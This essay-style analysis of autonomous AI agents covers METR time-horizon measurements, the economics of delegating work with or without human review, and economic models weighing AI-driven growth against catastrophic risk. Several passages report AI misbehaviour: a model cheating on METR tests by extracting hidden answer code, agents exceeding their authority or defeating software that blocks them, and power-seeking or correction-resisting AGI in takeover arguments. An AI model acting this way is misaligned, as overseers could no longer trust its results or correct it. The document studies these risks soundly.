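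Defenders have a better chance if they get a new ability before most attackers do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why defenders may often get this head start and why it is temporary. Training a system to classify the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The computation AI chips provided per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for this task about every nine months. Over four years, these rates would cut the cost by a factor of about 160 (4 × 40), close to the actual factor of at least 200.

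Pilz and colleagues write performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on computation for training. As chips and algorithms improve, f rises. The same performance then costs less, so more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same money also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose that a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual each keep their AI spending constant, and that a dangerous ability appears at a certain level of performance. The large developer reaches that level first, then the company, and finally the individual. By the time the individual has the ability, the large developer has much stronger models, which it could use to find weaknesses before anyone with a weaker model exploits them. It may also have more computers to run copies of its models. In practice, the leaders have increased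 their spending, which has widened the gap. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and its successor GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

The advantage can disappear in several ways. If performance reaches a ceiling, or if further gains stop being useful, the others catch up. A developer may not notice a dangerous ability until users find it. Some abilities may never need much money. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon. Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training.

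The theory also shows only that the richest actors will get a new ability first. They could use it to attack before anyone else had anything comparable to defend themselves with.

### Why obedience does not prevent misuse

Researchers call an AI system aligned, in a narrow sense, when it tries to do what its designers or users want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that aligning AI in this sense could make catastrophic misuse more likely. Their concern is AGI, but they think current systems might pose a milder version of the problem. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan through an AI that pursues its own aims, any more than through disloyal soldiers, but an AI that reliably does what it is told makes the plan feasible.

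They find the same tension in the methods that developers use today. Training on people's ratings makes a model more helpful and honest, which also improves its answers to dangerous questions. To counter this, developers train the model to avoid harm, but a small amount of further training can undo that. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method, in which a model supplies the ratings instead of people, also makes it easier to train harmful systems. Those best placed to use such methods for harm are a developer's own staff, or a government that coerces them.

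This argument applies better to seizing a country than to mass fraud. A coup may depend on every part of a plan working, but a fraudster whose agent botches half its jobs can run twice as many. Even a poorly aligned agent is therefore useful to a criminal when each attempt costs little to run.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the two aims need not conflict, depending on whose wishes the AI follows. An AI that follows only its users gives no weight to anyone they want to hurt. But if it is aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, helping one user rob or oppress the others would be a failure of alignment. A chatbot that refuses to help a thief, for the sake of other people, is a modest example.

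Somebody has to be able to correct the AI if its goals turn out to be wrong. An AGI that firmly held the goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed at it, but it might also resist its developer's corrections. If it accepts corrections, the wrong person may make them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't find a complete solution. They favour research on making a model's behaviour stable when people try to manipulate it, and on controls that limit the damage even if its goals are bad. They have more confidence in measures outside the model, such as independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm and checks on who the customers are, because these can reduce one danger without increasing the other. They conclude that some current alignment methods probably raise the risk of misuse but may still be worth using.

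### Harm without an attacker

Brundage and colleagues left unintended harm out of their report, but much of their reasoning also applies to loss of control. Suppose a company gives its agents a million tasks a month, and in one task out of 100,000 the agent does something seriously beyond its authority. That makes ten incidents a month, or a hundred if the company assigns ten times as many tasks. The damage per incident again depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can find a flaw in payment software for a thief can also exploit a flaw in software that blocks it from finishing its own task. It also needs no accomplices, so no colleague has a chance to refuse or raise the alarm.

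Other parts of the reasoning about misuse don't apply to loss of control. Checks on customers and the threat of prison work against criminals, but they don't prevent an honest user's agent from getting out of control. The large developers' lead gives everyone else time to prepare for misuse, but it also means those developers face loss of control first, because they run the most capable agents and nobody has a stronger model to help contain those agents.

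Without an attacker, something else also has to supply the motive for harm. One candidate is a badly stated goal. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of an AI that gets rid of regulatory oversight to maximise a company's profits. Another is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AGI with the wrong goal would have a reason to acquire them, even at people's expense. One objection is that a more direct method will often serve the goal better than seeking power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently capable system could do both. They call the power-seeking argument credible but not established, and they think the danger may be smaller when a goal has a natural end. No such theory is needed to explain the risk from today's models. A July 2026 working draft from Educated Guesswork says that AI models behave unpredictably and can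 cause serious damage even when nobody is attacking them, and that there is no known way to eliminate this risk entirely.

Bostrom's paper describes a powerful technology that did more than its makers intended. In 1954 American scientists tested a new kind of hydrogen bomb and expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The explosion reached 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

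Bostrom distinguishes between accidents caused by bad luck and accidents caused by rivalry. He imagines that the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1% chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to rule this out. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. A developer makes a similar choice if it knows its agents sometimes exceed their instructions but releases them because a competitor is about to do the same.

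## From unreliable demonstrations to paid work, 2023–2026

On 30 March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT, one of the first AI agents that the public could try. It worked much like the short "master" program that Tallinn had described in 2011. The user typed a goal, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, divided it into smaller tasks for AutoGPT to carry out with a web browser and a file store. For a while AutoGPT was the top trending project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

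A user of Auto-GPT built an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity and establish global dominance. ChaosGPT reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted insults about humankind on Twitter, but it had almost no ability to pursue its goals.

Honest users didn't get much out of AutoGPT either. When Will Knight of *Wired* asked it for a public figure's email address, it failed to find the right one. It often repeated tasks because the record of its earlier work no longer fitted into the amount of text GPT-4 could read at once. It also made up facts and then relied on them. OpenAI charged at least 3 cents for about every 750 words the model read and 6 cents for every 750 it wrote, so a hundred steps that each read 3,000 words and wrote 375 cost at least $15, whether or not the task succeeded. Avram Piltch of *Tom's Hardware* thought AutoGPT might be too autonomous to be useful,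 because it didn't ask what users meant or let them correct it along the way.

If an agent can't repair its mistakes, cutting its error rate from 1% of steps to 0.1% raises its chance of finishing a hundred-step task from 37% to 90%. With a mistake in 5% of steps it almost never finishes (0.6%). If s is the chance that a step succeeds, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of

n = ln(0.5) / ln(s)

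steps. This gives about 14 steps when s is 95%, 69 when it is 99%, and 693 when it is 99.9%. Someone who asks a chatbot single questions would hardly notice the difference between 99% and 99.9%, but it lets an agent do jobs ten times as long.

An agent can get the same benefit by correcting its mistakes. If it still goes wrong in 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of those mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error. The agent then finishes the hundred-step task about 90% of the time. This works for mistakes that leave a visible sign, such as a failed test, but an agent that has misunderstood the request may pass every test and not notice its mistake.

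### Time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, proposed a way to measure how long a job an agent can handle. They paid attention to how long the job takes a person. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of software tasks, some of which took seconds and others hours, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model tried each task about eight times. METR then fitted a curve to the results, which one can write as

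chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model has even odds on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may need only a few minutes.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to February 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) gives a figure of roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in the spring.

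| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | about 16 hours |

That is a 240-fold increase, or nearly eight doublings, in about three years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth up to 2025 mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use, all of which AutoGPT lacked.

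METR also publishes the much shorter task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, because few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. A forum user, tdo (2025), relayed METR's first results for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes. The real gap is wider because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so GPT-5 fails at some short tasks and completes some long ones. Giving an agent shorter tasks therefore improves its reliability less than the compounding formula predicts. The two results also determine the value of b, and the curve then implies a horizon of under 4 minutes at 95% and about half a minute at 99%. The data can't support such exact values so far from the middle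 of the curve, but the estimates suggest that a firm needing near-certainty could have given GPT-5 very little work.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, objects mainly on grounds of reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that a graph with a 50% success standard does not address reliable performance at all. He also points out that Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's tasks only by that standard, and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%.

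At the 50% success rate, though, METR had run out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, it needs tasks that the model mostly fails, but most of the tasks in its original calculation took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who called the estimates "extremely noisy". After testing Mythos Preview, METR said that its methods could no longer measure the strongest models accurately, according to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*.

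The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of growth. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Although no model had changed, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

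In June, METR (2026) met another difficulty when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended heavily on how METR detected these attempts and whether it counted them as successes. Employers face this problem too, because an agent that passes a check without doing the work looks successful.

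METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. For most of the new tasks, however, METR estimated how long people would take rather than timing them, so the newest figure is less certain than those for GPT-4 or o1.

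### Benchmark tasks and real jobs

A doubling horizon is less impressive if the tasks differ from paid work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers. He objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He also cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score every task, so none depends much on taste or judgement. The agent doesn't have to work with anyone else and rarely has to manage a scarce resource, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences.

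Kinniment and colleagues tested some work of the missing kind by asking models to design new tests of AI that METR could use in its research. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. There are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

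Developers' records of their own staff's work give a better idea of performance on real jobs. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. So agents had roughly even odds of completing real tasks of about three hours, while in METR's tests Astra had similar odds on tasks of about forty hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models for users.

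Naam, an author and investor, makes the same comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR timed capable programmers who had never seen the software, and they may need up to ten times as long as the person who maintains it. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam also finds that the gap has been growing.

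Even so, agents' success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. They are getting better at real work, but more slowly than at METR's tasks and from a much lower level. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, which could explain some of the increase. The same report states that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once, and over a tenth had at least sixteen, too many for anyone to follow step by step.

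### When it pays to delegate

A firm can profit from an agent that often fails, provided that someone can check its work cheaply. Let W be the cost of having a person do a task, a the cost of running the agent, r the cost of a review that catches every failure, and p the agent's success rate. When the reviewer finds a failure, a person does the task by hand after all. The average cost of delegating with a review is therefore

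a + r + (1 − p)W

This is less than W, the cost of never using the agent, when

a + r < pW

Suppose an online shop would pay an engineer $400 to fix a fault, while an agent's attempt costs $20 and reviewing its work costs $50. Delegating saves money if the agent's success rate, p, exceeds 17.5% ($70/$400). At these costs, a 50% success rate would cut the average bill from $400 to $270, though Marcus is right that it isn't reliable. If AutoGPT had succeeded at one such task in twenty, the shop would have spent $70 per task to save an average of $20.

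Whether delegation saves money depends as much on the review as on the agent. If the reviewer has to retrace most of the work and charges $350, the agent has to succeed 92.5% of the time before delegation saves money. Easier review is one reason agents became useful for programming early. Tests can catch many faults in a program within seconds, whereas a lawyer checking a contract drafted by an agent may have to read every clause and look up the law behind it.

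The firm can also skip the review. Let L be the loss that the firm itself suffers when a failure goes unnoticed. Delegation without a review costs a + (1 − p)L on average, and it is cheaper than delegation with one when

r > (1 − p)(L − W)

The right-hand side is what the review saves. The review catches a failure with probability 1 − p, and the firm then pays W for a proper repair instead of losing L. The agent's cost drops out because the firm pays it either way. The table sets the shop's own loss from an unnoticed failure at $3,000, except in the last column, which gives the loss below which the shop would drop the review.

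| Success rate | Average cost with review | Average cost without review | Drop the review if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $270 | $1,520 | $500 |
| 80% | $150 | $620 | $650 |
| 95% | $90 | $170 | $1,400 |
| 99% | $74 | $50 | $5,400 |

When the agent succeeds on 80% of jobs, the shop keeps its reviewer unless mistakes are cheap, but at 99% it lets the reviewer go even if a failure would cost $5,000. As agents improve, firms therefore stop checking jobs where failures would do more damage. Faster agents add to this pressure because, by Amdahl's law, waiting for the reviewer takes up a larger share of the total time.

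L includes only the firm's own losses. Suppose a faulty repair costs the shop $2,000 in refunds and lost sales, and also exposes its customers to $50,000 of fraud that the shop never has to pay for. At a success rate of 99%, the review saves the shop an average of $16 per job but costs $50, so the shop drops it. If the shop counted its customers' losses, the review would save $516 per job, far more than it costs. Economists call the customers' losses an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who make the decision and profit from it.

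Reviewers also miss some failures. A review that catches only a share c of failures saves c(1 − p)(L − W). If a reviewer catches half of them, the shop's limit at 99% rises from $5,400 to $10,400. A manager who finds that staff approve nearly everything without reading it can either make them read properly or stop paying for the approval, and stopping often makes more financial sense.

The calculation also assumes that running the agent costs little, which isn't true of the hardest work. METR measures this with the expenditure horizon, the budget above which a person achieves more than an agent for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Using interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates, METR calculated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain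 in speed, though it called this figure very uncertain. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run on the same problem. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so agents were cheaper than people only for small improvements.

### Revenue, output and profit

By 2026 customers were paying a great deal for AI. Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. The September figure of nearly $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) is much less certain because it came from unnamed sources. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, relied on a single source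 for Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $65 billion at the end of July. Annualised figures scale revenue from a recent period up to a full year. These figures also combine revenue from agents and from chatbots that only answer questions, so they don't measure how much customers pay for autonomy.

Developers' accounts of their own work are more direct evidence of autonomy. Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This share is a poor measure of labour saved, because an agent may write ten lines where a person would write three, and somebody still has to decide what to build. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or,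 in a separate question, 40% of its staff. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents' work a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. These researchers help to build the product and don't pay for it themselves, so other firms may well value it less.

OpenAI also reported Astra's results on tests that resemble office work. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a job with several steps, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. On a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor.

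Users report large time savings. One developer in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) finished a 90-page document in two days instead of two weeks, and another completed a year's project in two months. *One Useful Thing* describes giving an agent a couple of sentences of suggestions for a set of charts. The agent divided the job among other agents, did in minutes what would have taken the writer hours, and caught a mistake in the writer's arithmetic. This was close to what AutoGPT was supposed to do three years earlier. But people remember their successes, and none of these users could compare their work with the same job done without AI.

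Studies of programmers' output find smaller gains at later stages of production. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company whose managers had told staff to double their output with AI. The target eventually became achievable, mainly as employees gained experience with the tools and changed how they reviewed code. Human attention and judgement became the new bottleneck. The study covers only one company, but its result fits Gwern's argument about the person in the loop, and it suggests that a company wanting still more output will next try to ease this human bottleneck.

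The largest claim for agents' value concerns AI research itself. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the conclusion. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increases in spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

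Across business as a whole, the effect on profits is hard to find. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms that already benefited may have gained more, but wider use had not yet brought new firms a profit they could identify. Some of these may have passed their savings on to customers or spent them on the agents themselves.

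Adoption is also slow. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a US Census Bureau survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The survey counts any use of AI, so the share that lets agents work without close supervision must be smaller. But most American firms are small, so the overall share can stay low even while large employers hand over a lot of work. According to Faster, Please!, the delay is a matter of trust, and a new record for autonomy won't by itself persuade companies to give up control. They have good reason to wait, because under the delegation calculation, a firm that doesn't yet know p for its own tasks and can't check the results cheaply may lose money on an agent that does very well in METR's tests.

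## Estimates of what giving up autonomous agents would cost, 2023–2026

Giving up autonomous agents would mean losing any savings from them for a firm, and losing economic growth but avoiding some danger for a country. Since 2023, several economists have tried to work out when that trade-off would be worthwhile for a country. Nobody has measured the danger, so their models are most useful for showing which guesses the answer depends on.

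### How much danger growth is worth

The simplest of these models comes from Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that can replace people in research. It speeds up growth enormously, but it might also wipe out humanity. Society can run it for as many years, T, as it likes. Each year makes consumption per person grow at a rate g and carries a risk δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). If u(c) is the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from consuming c, and death counts as zero, society should choose the T that maximises

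e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI for one more year adds g × u′(c)c to utility, where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. With probability δ, it also destroys all of u(c). Society should therefore stop when g × u′(c)c equals δ × u(c), or

u(c) / (u′(c)c) = g/δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, which Jones puts at about six for the United States. A typical estimate values the remaining life of a 40-year-old American at $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 years, and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year. Running the AI at all is therefore worthwhile only if g/δ is more than six.

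If growth is 10% a year and the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, g/δ is 10. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption and today's consumption counts as 1, then u(c) = 6 + ln c. Because u′(c)c is always 1, a year of life is also worth 6 + ln c. This value reaches g/δ when ln c is 4, which means consumption has grown about 55-fold. At 10% a year, that takes 40 years, over which the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

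Despite the 55-fold increase, this gamble raises expected utility only to 6.7 (0.67 × 10), compared with 6 for a society that never runs the AI. The recommendation is also sensitive to the assumed risk. If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is only 5 and society should never start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the model doesn't establish whether society should run the AI for 40 years or not at all.

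The answer also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of risk aversion, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When γ is 2, utility in this example is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become, so the increase isn't worth much risk. The table gives Jones's results for a risk of 1% a year.

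| γ | Years of AI growth | Final consumption (today = 1) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones also considers a single decision to adopt AI that carries a one-time risk of extinction. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when γ is 3. Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, these limits would rise only to 7.1% and 2.6%.

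Longer lives make much more difference, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, people should accept a risk of up to 29% when γ is 2 and 26.5% when γ is 3. The case for a dangerous agent over safer Tool AI therefore depends on how many more lives the agent would save. AlphaFold, for example, helps medical research without taking actions. Jones doesn't separate the medical benefits of agents from those of tools.

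The model also gives no basis for choosing whose γ or whose consumption to use. As Jones notes, poor people have more to gain from growth and would accept more risk than rich people. But everyone would face the same risk of extinction, whoever decided to take it.

### Waiting, and damage that firms do not pay for

Jones leaves out the possibility of learning more about the danger before deciding. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, two economists at MIT, make this the centre of their model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each of an economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, such as disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks. They call that discovery a disaster, and when it happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

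In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that have adopted the technology then cannot stop using it, and the damage in a sector is one to five times its output. Each year without a disaster is weak evidence that none is coming, so under Bayes's rule the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40.

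A sector should switch to the new technology once its gain this year exceeds its expected loss from being stuck after a disaster. Sectors that could do little damage should therefore switch first, and the most dangerous should wait until people are fairly sure the technology is safe. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the last sector should switch after about 40 years.

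If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, the last sector should wait almost 60 years to adopt it. Faster growth lengthens the wait because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does proportionally more damage, so the damage also grows faster. They discount the future at 4% a year, which makes a permanent loss growing at 2.6% a year worth about 71 times its first year's amount (1 divided by 0.014), and one growing at 3.8% worth 500 times. Faster growth is a reason to wait only in sectors where the damage would exceed what the technology produces. Where the damage would be smaller, it is a reason to adopt sooner.

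Waiting is less useful if people learn about a danger only by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster comes at the same rate regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology, though they acknowledge that early use might speed up learning or increase the risk. For agents, learning probably requires use. If an agent seriously exceeds its authority in one task out of 100,000, a trial of 1,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of revealing this. That favours using agents early where they can do little harm, which is already close to the optimal policy in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

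Private firms will not wait as long as they should before adopting a risky technology. The online shop in the last section dropped a $50 review that would have saved its customers far more, because the shop did not bear their losses. Acemoglu and Lensman apply the same reasoning to a whole technology. In their illustration, damage is measured as a multiple of a sector's output, and a firm counts only the square root of that multiple, so it treats damage worth four times output as if it were worth twice output. It therefore switches too early, and the error is largest in the most dangerous sectors. Sectors can also adopt the technology in the wrong order. For example, they write that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might be among the first to adopt it.

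A tax on using the technology could correct this if it equalled the expected damage that the firm ignores. For the firm in the illustration, that is

20% × 5% × 50% × 2 × 71 = 71% of its output

The first three figures are the chance that a disaster is coming, the chance that, if so, it comes within the year, and the chance of being stuck with the technology. The 2 is the ignored damage as a multiple of output, and the 71 converts a permanent loss into a present value. If the technology grew at 3.8%, the 71 would become 500 and the tax would be five times the firm's output, which amounts to a ban. A government would need to know the growth rate very precisely to set such a tax.

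A single tax rate for all sectors would delay adoption but couldn't make them adopt in the right order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a cruder rule that could. Sectors with little potential for harm would be free to adopt the technology, and the rest would have to wait until a fixed date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, which is unrelated to the software sandboxes that confine agents. The government would need only a rough idea of which sectors are dangerous, and Acemoglu and Lensman note that the European Union already sorts uses of AI by risk.

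### Human decisions as a limit on growth

In these models, people choose whether to use AI or how fast to adopt it. How much autonomy the AI has doesn't enter into the calculation. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make it one of four steps to catastrophe. Their term p(doom) is the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes away people's power over their future. They write it as

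p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that someone develops AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people, and p₂ is the chance that such AI takes over the most important decisions. If it does, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing, and p₄ is the chance that goals that don't conflict at first come to do so later and nobody can correct them. If all four are 50%, p(doom) is about 19%. If people kept the important decisions to themselves and p₂ fell to 10%, p(doom) would be about 4%.

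Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity, with a realistic aversion to risk, would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction. If some risk always remained, the planner might prefer never to develop the AI that poses it. As in Jones's model, that preference changes if utility can rise without limit, though the planner would still pay a lot for safety.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, keeping people in charge also limits economic growth. They treat managerial, political and military decisions as tasks that production can't do without. If people keep making these decisions, they become the bottleneck that Gwern described, but for a whole economy. With full automation, output could eventually grow as fast as the stock of computing hardware, a rate they estimate at 20–30% a year from past trends. They conclude that explosive growth is possible only if AI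 takes over the decisions.

But they also assume that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over. They acknowledge that this leaves out people who misuse AI. A world that kept p₂ at zero would therefore be less safe than the formula implies.

### Tool World and Agent World

Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American research organisation, made the most direct estimate of what autonomy is worth. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two imaginary economies. In Tool World, AI can only help people, while in Agent World it can also replace them, and firms can make as many copies of an agent as their computers can run. Donors to the work included Jaan Tallinn, who had questioned the stability of Tool AI in 2011, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

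In Tool World, the economy's output Y is

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

K is physical capital, such as buildings and machines, L is the number of human workers, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is 0.35. In Agent World, output is

Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

Each of the N agents does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. If the agents together did as much work as all human workers, effective labour would double, and output would rise by 57% (2^0.65 ≈ 1.57) even with the same capital and technology.

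The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware society buys and how many agents each unit of hardware can run. Sytsma lets spending on hardware vary between 0.3% and 10% of GDP and assumes that hardware prices fall by 15% a year until they reach 1% of their 2025 level. The number of agents per unit of hardware varies a thousandfold between simulations. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help increase their own number, which then grows faster than the hardware alone would allow.

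Technology improves only through research. Sytsma prints the research equation in a form that doesn't match the explanation beside it, that ideas become harder to find when an exponent φ is above zero. The form that matches is

growth rate of A = λR / A^φ

R is the total research effort, λ sets the starting rate, and φ is about 0.45. Each time A doubles, it takes about 37% more research to keep technology growing at the same rate.

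The two worlds also differ in R. In Tool World, each human researcher counts as 1 + ψ researchers, where ψ is between 0.1 and 0.9, so AI less than doubles the research effort. In Agent World, each research agent counts as 1 to 20 additional researchers, and only hardware limits the number of agents.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025–2045, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities.

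| | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 is 3.55 times Tool World's, but a few simulations with explosive growth raise this average a lot. An economy that grew by 5.8% a year instead of 2.0% would be about 2.1 times as large after 20 years, and at the median rate of 4.6% it would be about 1.7 times as large. In the 2% of simulations where Tool World grows faster, by about 0.1 percentage points a year, agents are scarce and not much better than people.

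The number of agents that a unit of hardware can run affects the growth gap more than any other uncertain quantity. Spending on hardware and the agents' research ability also matter a lot. Nobody knows what these values will be, so the 3.8-point gap in average growth results from the ranges Sytsma chose. He presents the two worlds as extremes, not as forecasts.

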